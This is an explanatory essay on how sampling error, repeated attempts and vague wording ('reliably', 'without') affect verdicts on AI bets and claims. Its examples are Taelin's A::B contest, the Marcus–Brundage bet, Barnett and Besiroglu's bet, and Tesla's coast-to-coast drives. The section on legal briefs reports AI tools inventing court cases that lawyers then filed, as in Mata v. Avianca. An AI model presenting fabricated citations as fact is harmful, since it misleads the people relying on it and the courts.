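A prompt with a true success rate of exactly 90% meets the challenge as Taelin described it, yet it fails the test 38% of the time. To be fairly sure of winning the prize, an entrant needed a true rate of about 95%. A prompt at 85%, which doesn't meet the challenge, still passes more than one time in five. A score of 45 out of 50 is consistent with any true rate from about 78% to 97%.

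More trials reduce these errors for every prompt except those very close to the threshold. With 500 trials, a prompt that succeeds 85% of the time almost never passes, and one that succeeds 95% of the time almost always does. But a prompt that succeeds exactly 90% of the time passes about half the time however many trials the tester runs, because its score is about as likely to fall above 90% as below it. Since no test can always be right at the threshold, an evaluator can decide which success rates they need to tell apart and plan enough trials to do so.

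The second prize was $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that could solve at least 10 of 12 puzzles. A prompt that solves 80% of puzzles passes this test more often than not, compared with one time in twenty under the original rule. Part of the increase comes from the lower pass mark, since 10 of 12 is 83%. The rest comes from the small number of trials. If Taelin had required 11 of 12, which is slightly above 90%, the same prompt would still have passed 27% of the time.

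In these figures, every puzzle counts as equally hard. For the second prize, Taelin spread the twelve puzzles over a range of difficulties, so long ones came up more often than in a random draw. One entry scored 8 of 12, and only one of its four failures was a wrong answer. On the other three, the model hit the limit of 4,096 text tokens. Its user could reasonably argue that the model had the right method, but the rules counted all three as failures.

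Repeated attempts also weaken a decision rule. Taelin let people enter as many prompts as they liked for the $10,000. If entrants had submitted twenty prompts, each with a true success rate of 80%, there would have been about a 63% chance that at least one scored 45 or more out of 50. For the second prize, entrants ran the test themselves and reported the result. An 80% prompt has a 56% chance of passing in a single run, but a 91% chance of passing at least once in three. When the score of 8 of 12 appeared, another participant rightly asked whether it came from a single run.

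Even the second prize ended in a small dispute over wording. An entrant called choltha won it with a Claude 3 prompt that cost $2.76 to run on the twelve puzzles. Another, ismellpillows, had scored 11 of 12 with GPT-4 for $1.85. The prize was for the cheapest prompt "among all submitted by Wednesday", and ismellpillows had posted the hash in time but run the test after the deadline. Choltha thought this was too late. Ismellpillows had a good case, because a hash posted in time proves that the prompt existed before the deadline, which seems to be the reason for asking for one. But Taelin had already picked the winner. Ismellpillows congratulated choltha and said the argument wasn't about the money.

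### Longer rows and later models

Small error rates add up over the steps of a long puzzle, as they do over the details of a long picture prompt. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will solve 89% of 6-step puzzles, 48% of 36-step puzzles and 13% of 100-step puzzles. At 99.9% per step, it will solve 90% of the 100-step puzzles. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also finds that real models' accuracy varies from step to step and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

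This makes the gap between 12 and 20 tokens look like a difference of degree. A random 20-token puzzle takes about 13 steps on average, roughly twice as many as a 12-token one. The model that gets each step right 98% of the time would still solve about 77% of 13-step puzzles. Taelin thought the transformer itself made long puzzles intractable, however large the model. To show that, he would have needed to find a length at which better models and prompts stop helping, which he could not do with a contest that used only 12-token puzzles.

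Researchers have since built tests around the same idea of increasing the length until models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used programs to generate tasks that are easy but tedious for people, and made them larger until the leading models of the time could no longer do them. This is useful for finding a model's limit, but it can't show that the limit is permanent, because the researchers chose the sizes with those models in mind.

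*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 task generators, now includes A::B. It uses 10 tokens for the easy tests and 25 for the hard ones. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both old models by the end of 2026, were trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. They did well on most of the easy tasks, but their accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, the group that includes A::B, fell by 26% and 28% from the easy versions to the hard ones.

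*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) evaluates newer models on a close relative of the puzzle. A::B is a form of bracket matching, in which A# opens a bracket and #A closes it, and B# and #B do the same for a second kind. One group of tasks in the paper involves nested brackets. With the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off, accuracy on the tasks with long answers was already near zero by the time the problems were large enough for answers to start exceeding the length limit. Turning reasoning off removes the working space that Taelin allowed his entrants, so these failures don't support his 20-token prediction.

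The paper also uses a 90% pass mark, but its terms leave less room for dispute. Each model gets 128 examples at each of eight stated sizes, from 8 to 128. The researchers adjust the scores for guessing and report whether reasoning was on. They call a task "easy" for a model only if it reaches 90% at the largest size. On a task where guessing doesn't help, a model with a true success rate of 80% would pass at a given size about once in a thousand tries.

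## Bets whose terms say "reliably" and "without": legal briefs, bug-free code and washing dishes

Gary Marcus, who later disputed what Alexander's pictures proved, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Its terms mostly define success in words, rather than with a number as Taelin's did. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both promised to donate even if they win, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth his money.

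A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide. They have "broad discretion", can consult anyone they like, and may take months. They can also rule on how general the successful systems are, because ten separate systems with one skill each would not count.

The list grew out of a bet Marcus offered Elon Musk on 31 May 2022. Musk had just predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible and capable as a person, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks in 2029. The tasks were to explain a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write bug-free code, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) complained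 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In 2024 Marcus offered $1 million against a newer Musk prediction, and somebody else raised that to $10 million. Days later, Marcus reported in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he had still heard nothing.

Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking task so the bet wouldn't depend on robot hardware, and added six other tasks. They also made the film task stricter. In 2022 the AI only had to give an accurate account of the film, but now it has to do so without spoilers and without "making up anything that didn't actually happen".

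### The qualifiers in the ten tasks

The table sorts the tasks by the words that narrow them. To hallucinate, in this field, is to present something invented as fact.

| Task | Qualifier | Claim, if read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a new film | without "making up anything" | never claim |
| Answer questions about a new novel | "reliably" | rate claim with no rate |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | "without obvious hallucinations" | never claim, for obvious errors only |
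| Learn a new video game | "almost any" | rate claim over games |
| Write legal briefs | "without hallucinating any cases" | never claim |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code | "reliably", "bug-free" | rate claim about flawless programs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | "with little or no human involvement" | existence claim |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | "with little or no human involvement" | existence claim |
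| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | "with little or no human involvement" | existence claim |
| Convert proofs into symbolic form | "arbitrary" | claim about every published proof |

Except for the proofs, the terms don't set how many tries a system gets or how many must succeed. One of Marcus and Brundage's readers, who wanted to bet on Marcus's side, wrote that the bet seemed open to cherry-picking because "you can always get a single fluke", such as one brief with no invented cases.

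The cost limit makes it easier to pass with a fluke. The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, and the bettors suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work "on a per-task basis". If that budget is for a single brief, a team could generate hundreds of drafts, check them all, and submit the best. It could do much less of this if the budget has to cover every brief the judges ask for.

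These details matter because Brundage can lose only two tasks, and three of them (the books, screenplays and discoveries) would be beyond nearly all people. AI systems have recently proved several famous conjectures, which might win him the discovery task if the judges accept mathematics, a field with no Nobel Prize. But if he wins only one of those three, he needs all seven of the others. Even if the judges had an independent 95% chance of accepting each of the seven, they would have only a 70% chance of accepting them all. Marcus could therefore win because the judges read one qualifier strictly.

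The condition "with little or no human involvement" is also hard to check from a finished work. *Hurtling through 2026*, which scores a set of forecasts in August 2026, mentions visual novels (illustrated story games) whose makers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most had taken more human work than a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models that helped with the scoring agreed that AI had not yet met the harder condition of turning a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired human-made one.

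### Legal briefs without invented cases

If "without hallucinating any cases" means that the system must never invent a case, a few good briefs can't establish that it meets the terms. Suppose a system cites twenty cases in each brief and invents one citation in every thousand. About 98% of its briefs will be clean, so a lawyer who tries it once will probably find nothing wrong. The chance that ten briefs in a row are clean is 82%, and for a hundred briefs it is 14%. By the rule of three, the judges would need to see about 300 briefs without an invented case before they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's briefs contain an invented case.

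There is plenty of evidence that AI has invented cases. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly in cases where people represented themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, whose database grew from 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

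These decisions refute the claim that AI never invents cases, but they can't show how often it does, because nobody knows how many briefs people have written with AI. The 2,334 bad briefs would be 23% of 10,000 but 0.02% of 10 million. The decisions also involve whatever tools people happened to use, while the bet is about what AI can do by the end of 2027.

The count also leaves out many failures. The database covers court decisions, not the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations, according to Charlotin's description, which beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes. If a lawyer spots an invented case and deletes it before filing, the model has failed but no court will write about it. Even a failure that comes up in court can be missing. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society used Charlotin's data on American lawyers but left out an attorney whom judges had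 questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

Charlotin's count of decisions fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he mainly credits better models. This is plausible, because AI use seems to be rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people are using AI and courts are finding fewer invented cases, the failure rate has probably dropped. But a delay in finding decisions may explain part of the fall. The database has grown by about 1,620 decisions since December 2025, and only 1,390 of those are from 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 decisions from before 2026, and he may yet find more for the recent quarters.

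Matthew Lee (2026), a barrister who tracks British cases, writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he wrongly expected better technology to have made the problem minor by now. He also warns that some of his 100 entries are only suspected or disputed, and that being on the list doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

Sometimes nobody can tell where an invented case came from. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a brief for a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the brief properly but denied that generative AI had written that section. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without determining how the cases got there. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) pointed out that an online tracker of AI failures still listed generative AI as the system involved.

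Researchers can measure a rate if they choose the questions themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though the tools looked up real documents before answering. The study tested tools that are now old, and it tested answers to research questions rather than briefs. But a bet's judges could use a similar test of current systems, whereas even a perfect list of court decisions would not give them a rate.

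The judges would also have to decide what counts as hallucinating a case. In Charlotin's database, one record from Maryland in January 2026 lists one fabricated case, one fabricated exhibit or submission, and four misrepresented ones. Only the fabricated case breaks the bet's rule. A brief that cites real cases but describes them wrongly would not break it, so the judges would have to reject it for failing to be "cogent" and "persuasive".

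This is probably one of Brundage's easier tasks. A developer can connect a model to a program that looks up every citation in court records, and Hicks describes free tools that do this kind of checking. One commenter on the bet guessed early on that such checks might be enough for the briefs and the obituaries. If the judges required a system that could never invent a case, nobody could show that any system had passed. The bettors are unlikely to have meant this, since they presented the task as one that AI might achieve.

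### Ten thousand lines without a bug

In the code task, "bug-free" describes each program and "reliably" describes how often the system has to produce one. An AI that wrote flawless programs half the time would be remarkable, but most people wouldn't call it reliable.

A careful programmer who leaves one bug in every 1,000 lines will leave about ten in a program of 10,000 lines. If the bugs fall at random, the program has about a one in 22,000 chance of having none. For an even chance of a bug-free program, the programmer could leave no more than one bug in every 14,400 lines, and for a 95% chance, no more than one in every 195,000. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that humans can't consistently write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

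Such a program would also be hard to verify. Testing can find bugs but can't prove that none remain. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that a program matches an exact specification, but here the specification comes from an ordinary description or a conversation with a non-expert. If the user never said what should happen when two customers book the last seat at once, the parties to the bet could argue over whether what the program does is a bug.

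The creator of a prediction market on the 2022 version of this task described "bug-free" as "silly" and "untestable". In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, an AI passes if its program has no more bugs than a human's version. It can use existing code libraries as much as ordinary programmers do, and it doesn't have to handle highly specialised work such as an optimising compiler. In July 2025, traders gave an AI an 80% chance of passing.

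This is a big change to the wording, but Marcus's letter to Musk partly supports it. He defined AGI there as general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". On that definition, "reliably" means about as reliably as people, so an AI whose code is as good as a professional's should pass, though both would fail under the literal wording.

Two other readers objected to the line count because an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and 10,000 lines of a compact language such as Prolog can hold far more logic than 10,000 lines of wordy COBOL. Marcus and Brundage also exclude code that only connects existing libraries. The market's creator ignored this rule because it was unclear, and asked whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of machine-level instructions written from scratch.

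Stating a success rate doesn't help much if the tasks aren't specified. Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line* asked about reorganising a large program and required "95% average reliability". One trader thought this unrealistic. Another asked whether a single example would be enough or the creator would pick projects at random, and whether a person could help get the code to run. These choices could easily matter more than whether the standard was 90% or 95%.

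Forecasters have also been optimistic about the strict wording. The Metaculus page for LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023) lists a related question, on whether AI will reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. In September 2025 forecasters put the chance at 95%. They presumably don't expect anyone to demand proof that there are no bugs. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whom R&D World quotes alongside Marcus, calls current technology "very jagged", or uneven, but includes code writing among the things that "the AI can just do". By late 2026 there is much less doubt about whether a system can write a program of this length than about what the judges would accept as "reliably" and "bug-free".

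### Twenty proofs out of twenty

The last task is to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into symbolic form, so that a computer can check every step. "Arbitrary" could mean chosen at random or chosen by a sceptic. In the letter to Musk, the robot cook had to work in "an arbitrary kitchen", which Wadhwa and Marcus changed three days later to "any old random kitchen". A random kitchen is probably an ordinary one, but a sceptic might choose one with a broken stove and labels in Finnish.

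A footnote to the bet makes the proofs task much clearer. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about the task with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who first framed it. To pass the amended test, the system has to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-readable mathematics, or that the system can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. The bettors have not yet set this limit.

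If a system converts each paper with probability p, independently, it passes with probability p^20. The next table compares this with a rule that allows one failure.

| True success rate per paper | 20 of 20 | At least 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 96.6% | 50% | 85% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

A system that converts 96.6% of papers passes half the time, and one that converts 99% still fails almost one time in five. A perfect score shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 86%. The rule can therefore fail very good systems, and passing does not show that a system is nearly perfect.

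The footnote also doesn't specify how many attempts the system gets at each paper. A proof checker immediately shows whether a symbolic proof is valid, so the system can keep trying. If it succeeds on 80% of attempts, allowing three attempts per paper instead of one raises the share of papers it converts from 80% to 99.2%, and its chance of a perfect score from 1% to 85%. This assumes that every paper is equally hard and that the attempts are independent. A person would still have to confirm that the symbolic statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

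Some published proofs are wrong, and no system can legitimately convert a wrong proof. If 2% of papers had an error that nobody could repair, a random set of 20 would include at least one such paper about a third of the time. In 2022, a reader of Marcus raised the related problem of whether an AI should pass if it produced a different valid proof that also fitted the description. The judges would need the "final discretion" that the footnote gives them in both situations.

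The amendment still makes this the clearest of the ten tasks, because anyone with a suitable system can choose twenty papers and start. AI has recently produced computer-checked proofs of new results, which makes success look likely. But a lab that publishes its successes has not had to convert twenty papers that someone else picked.

### What forecasters and Marcus expect

In January 2025, 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page listed a 90% chance that AI would convert arbitrary proofs before 2030, and a 99% chance that it would reliably answer questions about a novel. These figures are compatible, since forecasters could expect AI to do most of the tasks eventually and still doubt that it would do eight by the end of 2027.

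That 83% is nearly two years old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the general public, AI experts and even forecasters with excellent records had mostly expected too little. Brundage's chances are therefore probably better than they looked in January 2025. Marcus presumably still expects to win. He told a technology summit in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026), and he and Brundage had agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

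### The bet with numbers

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded to a LessWrong post which argued that dangerously capable AI might be only three to seven years away. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven events, and they offered to bet that at most one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version that ran to 2030, at 3:1 odds in their favour. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

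Most of the events came with numbers:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with one program per problem
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using more than 10^30 calculations or $1 billion of hardware
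- fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software

The seventh was a robot that could "reliably" wash dishes, unload them from an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, "without breaking any dishes" and in less than 120% of the time people take. Read literally, this has the same problem as the legal briefs, but Barnett and Besiroglu added criteria that define reliability as an error rate below 1% over complete loading-and-unloading tests. An error is anything that would have a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary setting, whether or not a dish breaks. The robot has to start from a natural arrangement of dishes, and the human time comes from a published time study. A video counts as evidence only if its makers report how often the robot malfunctions and viewers can work out how long it takes to unload and stack at least ten dishes.

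These criteria replace "never" with an error rate that someone could test. A robot with an error rate just under 1% could meet the criteria for "without breaking any dishes" and still make three or four errors a year for a family that ran the dishwasher daily. The criteria also don't set a minimum number of tests. Ten runs without an error give an observed rate of 0%, but, as with the briefs, it would take about 300 such runs to support a true rate below 1%. In a dispute, the parties would email the first author of the paper, blog post or video and ask whether the system met the conditions. The author would know the robot well, but would also have an obvious reason to say yes.

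Under the driving term, Tesla's figures had to include mistakes that a human driver prevented and cover a reasonable range of weather and roads. A mistake was major if, without human help, the car would have grossly violated a traffic law, crashed, failed to reach its destination or seriously endangered someone. By the rule of three, supporting the claimed rate would take about 300,000 miles without such a mistake.

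The bet was settled without anyone testing a robot or a car. Within months of the bet, Google's Minerva model made a large jump on MATH, and Barnett cut his estimate of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. He conceded in March 2023, Besiroglu conceded that December, and both men paid. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost when he conceded. For example, GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on every one of the 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought losing was only a matter of time and he didn't want to win on a technicality.

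Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* stayed open because it depended on the seven events, not on the concessions. Traders still gave them an 8% chance in February 2025, more than a year after Besiroglu had paid up. That summer, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A later commenter on the bet noted that AI had met all the benchmark conditions but neither of the two "real world" ones, the dishes and the driving. In his retrospective, Barnett had written that the dishes prediction was the only one of the seven he still thought was fundamentally right.

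### Judges or numbers

Barnett's retrospective is also the best evidence against relying on numbers, because several of his precise terms measured something easier than he had in mind. He had taken other people's word that MATH was difficult, but when he finally downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. APPS was worse, because a program could pass every test and still have bugs. He had also failed to notice that many people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

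A good panel can correct for such mistakes. One reader of Marcus and Brundage described a long argument about whether a film's audience is meant to see one character as a Nazi sympathiser. People who had watched the film more than five times still couldn't agree. One of the bettors replied that the judges had broad discretion, and that a great answer would be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. A numerical rule that gave credit for this answer would be hard to write. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* also defends discretion. Its creator wanted to follow the spirit of the question rather than resolve the market on a technicality, but asked people not to trade until they had asked him enough clarifying questions.

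When judges have discretion, people have to predict their rulings as well as the technology, as they did with Edwin Chen's rulings on the image bet. Marcus and Brundage can each believe that they are winning until the judges explain what "reliably" means. Barnett conceded early, but neither Marcus nor Brundage can do so with much confidence.

Judges are also better at assessing quality than at estimating rates. A panel of lawyers can decide whether five briefs are persuasive, but five are too few to show whether the system invents a case in one brief out of ten or one out of a thousand. The worse system would produce five briefs with no invented cases 59% of the time, and the better one 99.5% of the time. The panel would need to read more briefs to tell the two systems apart, however much legal experience its members had.

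The footnote on proofs sets a number and leaves room for discretion in unforeseen cases, and the same arrangement could work for the other tasks. Marcus and Brundage still have a year to agree on how many briefs the judges should ask for and how many may contain an invented case. The judges would still have much to decide, including whether the briefs are good.

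## Driving coast to coast without an intervention

In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. One demonstration drive would have settled this existence claim, but none took place by the end of 2017 or in the seven years after. In December 2025 a Tesla owner rode from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over from the car. A few weeks later another team went from Los Angeles to New York. People still disagree about whether either trip was what Musk had promised, and about how much anyone can conclude from one trip.

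A car had come close thirty years earlier. In July 1995 two researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98.2%. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), they had to take the wheel on new roads without lane markings, and when low sun or shadows confused the software. The van only steered, and *No Hands Across America!*, from the university's Robotics Institute, mentions in brackets that the researchers worked the throttle and brake. The percentage also doesn't show how often they took the wheel, since fifty miles of human steering could be one long stretch or hundreds of short corrections.

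David Moss, a lidar (laser-scanning) equipment salesman from Washington state, made the December trip in his Model 3. The car used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and navigates but requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* reports that the car covered the 2,732.4 miles to Myrtle Beach in two days and 20 hours. The trip was part of a streak without an intervention that had already passed 10,000 miles. By July 2026 Moss was reporting more than 20,000, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*.

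In January 2026, Alex Roy, an investor who had tried the route with successive versions of FSD, made the New York run with two companions in a 2024 Model S. They covered 3,081 miles, some of them in snow, in 58 hours and 22 minutes, including about ten hours of charging. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reported that Roy had recorded the whole drive with two cameras.

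### What people disputed

Moss's trip ended in Myrtle Beach instead of New York. CleanTechnica said it only "sort of" fulfilled Musk's promise, because New York is harder to drive in and Tesla hadn't made the trip itself. Hurd also objected to the route, and asked what use self-driving was if it only worked in perfect conditions. Roy's run resolves the objection about the route, but Roy was also a customer, so the objection that Tesla hadn't made the trip itself still applies.

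A customer's successful drive in an ordinary car is arguably better evidence of what the product can do than a drive by the company, which can rehearse the route and prepare its car in ways that an owner can't. But Musk also forecast a date, and even if the customer's drive counts, Tesla missed that date by eight years.

Charging caused a smaller argument. Towards the end of his trip, Moss visited a test track that had no charger, and his hosts brought one to the car because they did not want to risk any miles without FSD. *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*, in the newsletter AGI Friday, cites this as a sign of how "touch-and-go" the record was. A reader called the description a misrepresentation, since Moss had used Tesla's normal charging network for the trip as a whole, and the newsletter's author added a note about the dispute. Bringing the charger to the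 car did not break the "without an intervention" condition, but it removed a few miles on which Moss might have had to intervene.

To protect their record, Roy's team also kept FSD on during a 90-minute detour to collect a member they had left at a rest stop in western Pennsylvania. Even so, FSD disengaged once because Roy accidentally touched the wheel. He still called the run "zero-intervention", which is reasonable if an intervention means a person correcting the car, but not if it means a person taking control for any reason. Tesla's streak counter, as SlashGear describes it, resets when a human touches the brakes or steering wheel, so it would presumably have counted two shorter stretches.

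The most important dispute is whether a drive counts as autonomous if someone in the driver's seat has to be able to take over. AGI Friday argues that it doesn't, even if that person never does. It concedes that counting actual interventions would be a cleaner measure given enough miles, but a drive of a few thousand miles may succeed just because no child ran into the road.

If the human watching the road never intervened, the car drove itself across the country, and the trip would have gone the same way with an empty seat. The human's presence still matters when deciding how to use the car next, because an owner who reads a book on the following trip is relying on the car to handle events that may not have come up on this one.

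The driver also decides what needs an intervention. A cautious driver may brake whenever the car gets close to a lorry, and an impatient one may take over because the car is slow to turn. CleanTechnica's writer doubted he would have had the patience to leave the car alone for the whole trip. Counts of everyday interventions therefore overstate how often the software makes a dangerous mistake. A driver who badly wants a record may instead fail to intervene when he should.

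### How far the miles go as evidence

Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents Moss's trip as evidence of the system's "reliability, capability and ease". "Capability" is fair, but "reliability" is a rate claim. If each mile is a trial, the rule of three gives the highest rate of interventions that the clean miles leave plausible:

| Drive | Clean miles | Interventions, at 95% confidence |
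|---|---|---|
| Moss, coast to coast | 2,732 | fewer than about one per 910 miles |
| Roy, to New York | 3,081 | fewer than about one per 1,030 miles |
| Moss, streak | 20,000 | fewer than about one per 6,700 miles |

If Roy's accidental touch counts as an intervention, the upper limit on his rate rises to about one per 650 miles. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year in a car that needs an intervention every 910 miles would have to step in about fourteen times a year. The coast-to-coast drive is consistent with that rate or a far lower one.

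Even these limits are too generous, because they assume that someone picked the stretch of road in advance and would have reported the result either way. Suppose FSD needs one intervention per 1,000 miles. A single attempt at Moss's trip would then have about a 6.5% chance of finishing without one. If twenty owners tried it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 74%, and most people would hear about the successful trip rather than the failures. Roy's team had already made several attempts with earlier software, so their success is somewhat like a pass@k result, though the software was improving between attempts.

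One failure did get attention, because the people in the car were Tesla influencers. In August 2025, Justin Demaree and a friend left San Diego for the East Coast in a nearly new Model Y. ClubAlfa's *Tesla’s coast-to-coast FSD test ends in failure after just 60 miles* reports that after about 60 miles, the car hit a metal ramp lying on the highway at about 75 mph, without braking or steering away. They carried on, but the car later refused to charge, and a service centre in Tucson found that the main battery had failed. Technicians thought the battery already had a defect, and Tesla paid for the repair. A driver who doesn't react in time has not intervened, so a drive can be "without an intervention" even if the car hits something at full speed.

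Streaks are selected even more strongly than trips, because a streak starts after the last intervention and drivers report it once it is long. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions by the end of September 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report by the Chinese company Tencent's technology desk. Suppose 100,000 of those drivers each cover 20,000 miles, and the car needs an intervention every 2,000 miles on average. We would expect four or five of them to finish without an intervention, but we would learn little about the average car from their streaks.

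This does not rule out Moss's record as evidence. He drove at least half of the 20,000 miles after becoming well known for the first 10,000, so those later miles are closer to a test announced in advance. Taken alone, 10,000 miles without an intervention support a rate below about one intervention per 3,300 miles, for his car, his roads and his judgment of when to intervene.

That last condition is a serious one. To keep his streak, Moss put up with large potholes and with the car getting turned around in parking lots. Another driver might have taken over in either case. Some people worry that drivers will wait too long to take over in a real emergency to protect a streak. A public streak therefore gives the driver, who also grades the trials, a reason to grade leniently and possibly to drive less safely.

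In a 2024 evaluation, the independent company AMCI Testing drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles on city streets, country roads and highways. ClubAlfa reports that the software could handle a situation perfectly dozens of times and then fail at it without warning, so a long stretch without an intervention could also be misleading. Even many miles of easy motorway are poor evidence of how the software will handle a left turn across traffic.

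### Why safety takes hundreds of millions of miles

Most interventions do not prevent a death, so to find out whether a car is as safe as a human driver, a tester has to count much rarer events. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this would take, using the exact form of the rule of three with each mile as a trial.

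American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show a rate that low at 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, equal to roughly 100,000 of Moss's coast-to-coast trips. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. The same calculation gives much smaller numbers for more common events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
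|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

At these rates, an average driver has about a 96% chance of covering 20,000 miles without a reported crash. So even if Moss's car had driven his whole streak unsupervised, a crash-free record would barely distinguish it from an average human driver, or one several times worse.

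The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that better cars are harder to assess, because the failures that testers need to count become rarer. They concluded that developers would need other methods besides test-driving to establish safety before selling the cars.

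RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that autonomous cars in wide use would cover more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. This is a reason to deploy them despite some uncertainty when they are probably at least as safe as human drivers, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to find out whether they are.

### Robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat

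Driverless taxis avoid the argument about a human ready to take the wheel, and they have driven far more miles than any one owner. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. By July, customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor on board, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. On 3 September, Tesla announced its millionth mile without a monitor, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. By the end of that month, the total was nearly 2 million.

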